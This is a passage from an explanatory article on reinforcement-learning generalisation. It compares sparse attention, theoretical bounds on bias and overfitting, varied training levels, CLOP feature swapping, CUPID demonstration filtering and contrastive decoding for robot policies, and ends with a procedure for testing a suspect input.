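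Maps of the agents' attention offer some further support. On an unseen Dodgeball level, the sparse agent attended to the areas it was facing, much as it had in training. The agent with a pixel mask attended partly to the area around itself and partly to places with no obvious importance. But the maps cover only a few screens and, as in Pong, can't show how a policy uses the highlighted areas.

### Better learning and the generalisation gap

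The training returns change the interpretation of these gains. In Dodgeball, sparse attention scored 7.10 points more than ordinary attention on unseen levels, but it also scored 7.91 points more on the training levels. The generalisation gap therefore grew:

| Game | Gap with ordinary attention | Gap with sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 1.48 | 2.29 |
| Bigfish | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Maze | 0.90 | 4.36 |
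| CoinRun | 1.26 | 0.67 |
| Leaper | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The gap was wider with sparse attention in eight of the 10 games, so much of the benefit on unseen levels came with better learning of the game overall. Closing connections may have made learning easier by removing distractions, as ANF did for the simulated robots.

A wider gap between returns on training and unseen levels does not by itself mean that the sparse agents generalised worse, because they can still keep a larger share of their training return. On unseen levels, they kept 83% in Dodgeball and 82% in Bigfish, compared with 72% and 79% for ordinary attention. Sparse attention also had a smaller gap than the convolutional network in eight of the 10 games.

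In Maze, by contrast, sparse attention raised the training return by 3.99 points but the return on unseen levels by only 0.53, so the return on unseen levels fell from 84% to 55% of the training return. The agents had apparently memorised much of what they needed for the training mazes. Horsch and colleagues expected sparsity to help less here, since an agent can ignore little of a maze. When they varied α, every degree of sparsity they tried helped in Dodgeball, but sparsity made much less difference in Maze.

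The best evidence for a smaller gap comes from games where the two kinds of attention learned the training levels about equally well. In Leaper, sparse and ordinary attention had training returns of 9.75 and 9.74, and returns on unseen levels of 9.11 and 8.88. In CoinRun, sparse attention did slightly worse in training but 0.42 points better on unseen levels. Both improvements on unseen levels are small, at about twice their standard error. In games such as Dodgeball, a researcher could make a similar comparison by testing the sparse agent when it first matches the ordinary agent's final training return.

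## What removing an input can cost, and the alternatives

If a designer or a learned mask hides an input that the agent needs, more training data cannot make up for the loss in performance. Keeping an input that the agent doesn't need also reduces performance, but this loss shrinks as the data grow. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) derived an upper limit for each loss in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*.

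### Bias and overfitting

They consider an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot observe the full state. Its history H contains everything it has observed, done and earned so far. The policy receives only a summary of this history, φ(H), which may leave out some sensors or all but the latest observations. Let π* be the best possible policy, π_∞ the policy the agent would learn from the summary with unlimited data, and π_D the policy it learns from its actual data D. If V is a policy's expected return, the agent's loss is

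V(π*) − V(π_D) = [V(π*) − V(π_∞)] + [V(π_∞) − V(π_D)].

The first bracket is the bias caused by what the summary leaves out. The second bracket, averaged over the datasets the agent might have received, is the overfitting caused by limited data.

Theorem 1 limits the bias. Given the full history, the environment is in state s with probability b(s|H). Given only the summary, the probability is b_φ(s|φ(H)). Suppose that for every history the differences between these probabilities, added up over all states, come to at most ε. Then

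bias ≤ 2·ε·R_max / (1 − γ)³,

where R_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor.

Theorem 3 limits the overfitting. Let K be the number of different values the summary can take, |A| the number of actions, and n the number of recorded transitions for each combination of a summary value and an action. With probability at least 1 − δ,

overfitting ≤ [2·R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √( (1/2n) · ln(2·K·|A|^(1+K) / δ) ).

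A policy assigns one of |A| actions to each of K summary values, so there are |A|^K possible policies. The more possible policies there are, the more likely a poor one is to look best by luck in a small dataset.

For large K, the second limit grows roughly as √(K/n). Adding one irrelevant yes-or-no input doubles K, the number of combinations. Keeping the limit the same then requires twice as many transitions for each combination, or four times the data in total. Ten such inputs would require about a million times the data.

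As n grows, the limit on overfitting falls towards zero, but the limit on bias does not depend on n. Removing a mildly useful input may therefore help an agent that has little data, but should hurt one that has plenty. If an input adds nothing to what the others reveal about the state, ε is zero and removing it does no harm, however much data the agent has. This applies to redundant inputs and to random numbers, such as those Grooten and colleagues added to their robots' sensor readings.

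François-Lavet and colleagues describe both limits as loose. The small Karel network had 80 possible inputs and five actions. With γ = 0.95, rewards of up to 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit on its overfitting would stay above 20, the largest possible return, until the data contained about 44 million transitions, but the agents learned four of their five tasks in two million steps. Neural networks also treat similar inputs alike instead of learning each combination separately, so the amount of data they need grows much more slowly than in the formula.

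The experiments support the general trade-off. François-Lavet and colleagues generated 50 small random environments with five states, five observations and two actions. The observation identified the state correctly half the time. The policies received the current observation, either alone or with the previous one or two observations and actions, so the number of possible inputs, K, was 5, 50 or 500. With few recorded trajectories, the shortest history gave the highest return, and the best length increased with the amount of data. Deep Q-networks overfitted less than policies calculated from simple counts, but they too overfitted more with longer histories.

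In a more realistic test, an agent managed the electricity of a simulated house with solar panels, a battery and hydrogen storage. The solar data came from a real customer in Belgium. The agent could infer something about the time of day, the weather and the season from past consumption and production. Agents given a longer history of these inputs did better when they trained on a full year of varied days. When the researchers replaced much of that year with repeated blocks of days, cutting its variety by a factor of up to 16, a short history worked better.

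Neither term covers a spurious correlation that holds throughout the training environment, such as the dashboard light's, because unlimited data would contain it too. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that an agent with infinite data and computation would still learn only the training task. No learning algorithm can overcome too large a difference between the training and test tasks. Removing the light can therefore help even when data are plentiful, although the two theorems alone would suggest keeping any input that is informative in training.

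### When different situations look the same

Removing inputs can make situations that call for different actions look the same to the agent. On Karel's staircase, the agent could tell such situations apart by remembering only its last action.

Other tasks need much more memory. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) introduces SparseMaze, which has corridors two cells wide so that the agent cannot rely on following a wall. An agent that can sense only neighbouring cells has to remember which cells it has visited. The 20 × 20 training map has up to 324 cells inside its outer wall, and the 100 × 100 test map has up to 9,604.

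They trained PPO agents with a GRU, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. They also used FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves programs, to produce a policy in Python.

| Policy | Return on 20 × 20 maps | Return on 100 × 100 maps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with GRU (30 training runs) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| FunSearch program (one run) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

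In SparseMaze, the reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the networks reached it in only about one test in ten. Rajabpour and colleagues present SparseMaze as a task that needs memory structures, such as queues, that networks struggle to learn. The project page for *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* still describes the task this way.

But the program had far more information than the task is supposed to allow. The listed code reads the complete map of the walls and the positions of the agent and the goal. It then runs a breadth-first search, which explores the map outwards from the agent until it finds a route, and returns the whole list of moves before the agent takes a step. The program therefore never has to explore the maze or remember an earlier observation. The network apparently received only the four local perceptions and its last action, so it had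 to find the goal without being given its position.

A fairer comparison would therefore give the network the map and the goal, or restrict the program to the local perceptions. The experiment also provides little evidence about generalisation, because the networks had already failed on maps of the training size. They may have failed because they lacked the map, because learning to use memory is difficult, or because an agent rarely earns the reward while exploring. Training a network with the map would show how much of the failure came from removing it.

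### More varied training levels

Instead of deleting an input, a designer can often add training levels that break the input's correlation with the right action, such as levels where the car's dashboard light is wired differently.

The number of levels this takes varies widely. In the 2019 paper by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues that introduced CoinRun, agents with a small convolutional network overfitted substantially on fewer than 4,000 training levels and still overfitted on 16,000. Bertoin and Rachelson trained PPO agents with the larger IMPALA network on 200 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun, and the agents scored 10.0 on those levels and 9.0 on new ones. The two versions of the game differ, so the network may not explain all of the improvement. In Bigfish, another Procgen game, 200 levels were far too few, and the same kind of agent scored 18.1 in training but 4.3 on new levels.

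The number of training levels matters less than whether the misleading feature varies across them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always in the same place, and the agents ran past it when it was moved. The range of variation also matters. Demonstrations at ten table heights, for example, gave a robot little help at heights outside that range. If the agent's own routes create the correlation, exploration and a large replay buffer can supply the missing variety.

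### Swapping features during training

Bertoin and Rachelson developed a method, CLOP (channel-consistent local permutation), that adds variety inside the network instead of in the levels. A convolutional network turns the screen into a coarse grid, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing what is there. During training, CLOP changes the last such grid:

1. It goes through the cells in a random order.
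2. With probability α, it swaps the contents of a cell with those of a randomly chosen neighbour. All the numbers in a cell move together, so an enemy still looks like an enemy.
3. The policy chooses its action from the altered grid.

At test time, the network receives the grid unchanged. The idea is that if jumping is right in one situation, it is usually still right when the objects are in slightly different places. But a policy that has memorised the exact position of a cloud no longer gets the same cue each time.

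Bertoin and Rachelson trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games for 25 million steps. The table gives some of the agents' average scores, first on the training levels and then on new ones.

| Game | PPO | PPO with CLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 18.1 → 4.3 | 26.8 → 19.2 |
| Dodgeball | 10.8 → 3.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 |
| Leaper | 7.1 → 6.5 | 9.9 → 9.2 |
| CoinRun | 10.0 → 9.0 | 10.0 → 9.1 |
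| Plunder | 8.9 → 6.1 | 6.8 → 5.4 |

The generalisation gap shrank in 15 of the 16 games, and by nearly 30% on average across all of them. Scores on new levels rose in 13 games and fell in CaveFlyer, Ninja and Plunder. Bertoin and Rachelson suspect that the agents in these three games needed longer training. In Plunder the gap halved, from 2.8 to 1.4, only because the training score fell by more than the score on new levels.

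Dodgeball is the clearest success. Its training score rose by only about 8%, but its score on new levels more than doubled, so better learning of the training levels cannot explain most of the gain. In Bigfish, the training score also rose considerably.

In a separate comparison on three games at the hard setting, CLOP did better than dropout, which randomly deletes features, and cutout, which covers random blocks of the image. Cutout often made the agents worse than ordinary PPO. Randomly hiding parts of an image also hides things the agent needs, whereas CLOP swaps neighbouring cells, so those things stay close to where they were.

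CLOP still helped, though less, when the swaps could cross the whole grid or mixed the numbers from different cells, so some of its benefit seems to come from disturbing the features in any way. CLOP would probably do little to stop a policy relying on the dashboard light, because moving the light slightly does not change whether it is on.

### Removing harmful demonstrations

In imitation learning, a designer can also break a correlation by removing some of the demonstrations. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a real robot arm that had to pull a book from a shelf. The arm had to pull vertically if another book lay on top of the target, and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but each movement occurred more often with one background colour, which was white for the horizontal pull.

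All the tests used the white background. The original policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall. CUPID found the demonstrations responsible in four steps:

1. Run the trained policy 25 times and give each run τ a return R(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For each action in these runs, estimate how its probability would change if training gave slightly more weight to a given step of a demonstration. An influence function, a formula based on the network's gradients, provides this estimate without retraining.
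3. Score each demonstration ξ by adding up these influences and weighting them by the outcome: Ψ(ξ) = average over runs of (R(τ)/T) · Σ influence, where T is the number of steps in a run. A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely loses points.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train a new policy.

The lowest scores went mainly to horizontal pulls with a white background. After filtering, success rose from 11 of 25 trials to 21 (84%). The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

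It is less certain that the new policy stopped using the colour. Removing horizontal pulls on white could also have taught the policy to pull vertically more often whenever the background was white. Tests with the other colour would help distinguish these two explanations.

CUPID uses the outcomes of the runs but needs no label for the misleading input. A competing method, Demo-SCORE, compared the states in successful and failed runs and apparently identified the stacked book, which was present when the policy failed, as the cause. Two methods that favoured smooth, predictable demonstrations kept too many horizontal pulls and hardly improved the policy.

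Calculating the scores used for filtering takes about as much computation as training the policy, and the test runs have to include conditions in which the policy fails. Filtering can also lower performance, as it did in one simulated task, Square, when almost any of the demonstrations were removed.

### Comparing predictions with and without the object

A designer who can't retrain a policy can still correct its actions while it runs. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, run the policy twice at each step, once on the camera image o and once on a copy ô from which software has removed the target object and filled in the background. They then combine the two sets of action probabilities:

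π*(a | o) = (1/C) · π(a | o) · [π(a | o) / π(a | ô)]^α.

Here C makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the correction. If an action is just as likely without the object, something else in the image must be prompting it. The ratio therefore favours actions that depend on the object.

Suppose a can stands on the left, but the position of a lamp makes the policy reach right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. With the can removed, the policy reaches right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. For α = 1, reaching left gets a weight of 0.4 × (0.4/0.1) = 1.6 and reaching right gets 0.6 × (0.6/0.9) = 0.4. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the arm reaches left 80% of the time.

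Wu and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks, with 300 trials each. These are the average success rates when an automatic detector located the object:

| Model | Original | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Octo | 13.8% | 17.9% |
| π0 | 63.9% | 69.6% |

Despite gains elsewhere, Octo's success at closing a drawer fell from 31.0% to 21.0%. The best strength ranged from α = 0.2 for π0 to α = 1.0 for Octo.

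On six tasks with a real arm, the method raised π0's average success rate by 108%, but the robot took 24% longer to complete the tasks. A large relative gain can also be small in absolute terms. In the hardest task, stacking a cube, the robot succeeded in two of 20 trials, up from one.

The evidence that spurious correlations caused the original failures is mixed. Moving a patch of light lowered OpenVLA's performance by 36%, and moving a drawer's handle lowered it by 32%. The patch of light is irrelevant to the task, but input shift could also explain the first drop. The handle's position may well affect how the robot should move, so the second drop need not involve a spurious correlation.

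The method can also discount information that the policy needs. In the bookshelf task, the right movement depends on the book above the target. If the software removed only the target, the policy might still pull vertically because of the upper book, and the formula would count that correct response as a distraction. To prevent this, the designer would have to include both books among the relevant objects.

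### What each option requires

| Option | Knowledge | Control of the data | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the input | Which input is at fault, and whether the agent needs it | None | Retraining |
| Vary the levels | Which features may change at test | The ability to create or collect new levels | Often longer training |
| Swap features | None about particular inputs | None | Negligible |
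| Filter demonstrations | None about particular inputs, but examples of failure | The ability to remove recordings | About as much as training, plus retraining |
| Contrast predictions | Which objects matter | None | At least two predictions per step |

Varying the levels is usually the best choice for an agent in a simulator, because the designer can often change a suspect feature easily and the policy can still use any real information the feature carries. For a robot, new data may take days to collect, so deleting an input or filtering the recordings becomes more attractive. Feature swapping takes little effort, so it is worth trying on image-based agents even when nobody knows which cue is at fault. Contrasting predictions suits a finished model that the designer cannot retrain.

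Designers can combine these options. For example, they might delete a timer the agent doesn't need and vary the position of a coin it does need. However, only the evidence for varied levels and feature swapping comes from reinforcement learning. Filtering and contrasting have so far been tested mainly on robots that learned from demonstrations.

### Testing a suspect input

A designer who suspects one input can start with the cheapest test:

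1. **Intervene on the input.** Change it in the trained policy's observations and leave everything else the same. For the dashboard light, this means switching it on along a straight and off before a corner. The changed values should stay within the range the agent met in training, to avoid input shift. If the actions stay the same across many states, the policy is probably not using the input, and deleting it is unlikely to fix the failures.
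2. **Retrain without the input.** Train several agents with it and several without it, for the same number of steps. Check first whether another input, or the agent's memory, could supply the same cue. If the budget allows, train a third group that keeps the input but receives it with the suspected correlation broken.
3. **Compare training and test returns.** The test has to break the suspected correlation, which new levels from the same generator may not do.

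A lack of response in the first test is not a reason to delete the input, as the ignored row in Diversion showed. Retraining gives better evidence about whether the agent needs it:

| Training return without the input | Test return without the input | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Higher | The input was unnecessary and caused failures at test | Leave it out |
| Lower | Higher | The input was useful in training but misleading at test | Try restoring it with the correlation broken |
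| Lower | Lower | The agent needs the input | Restore it |
| Similar | Similar | The input is redundant, or another one carries the same cue | Test related inputs together |

In the second case, the training return may be lower because the agent lost real information, or only because it lost a shortcut that worked on the training levels. Testing the third group of agents can settle which. If they do better at test than the agents without the input, the input contains information worth keeping.

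The options should be compared by test return, not by generalisation gap. Trying many deletions and keeping the one with the highest test return will exaggerate its benefit, because some of that return will be luck. François-Lavet and colleagues avoided this in the solar-powered house experiment by training on one year of data, choosing the network on a second and measuring its performance on a third.
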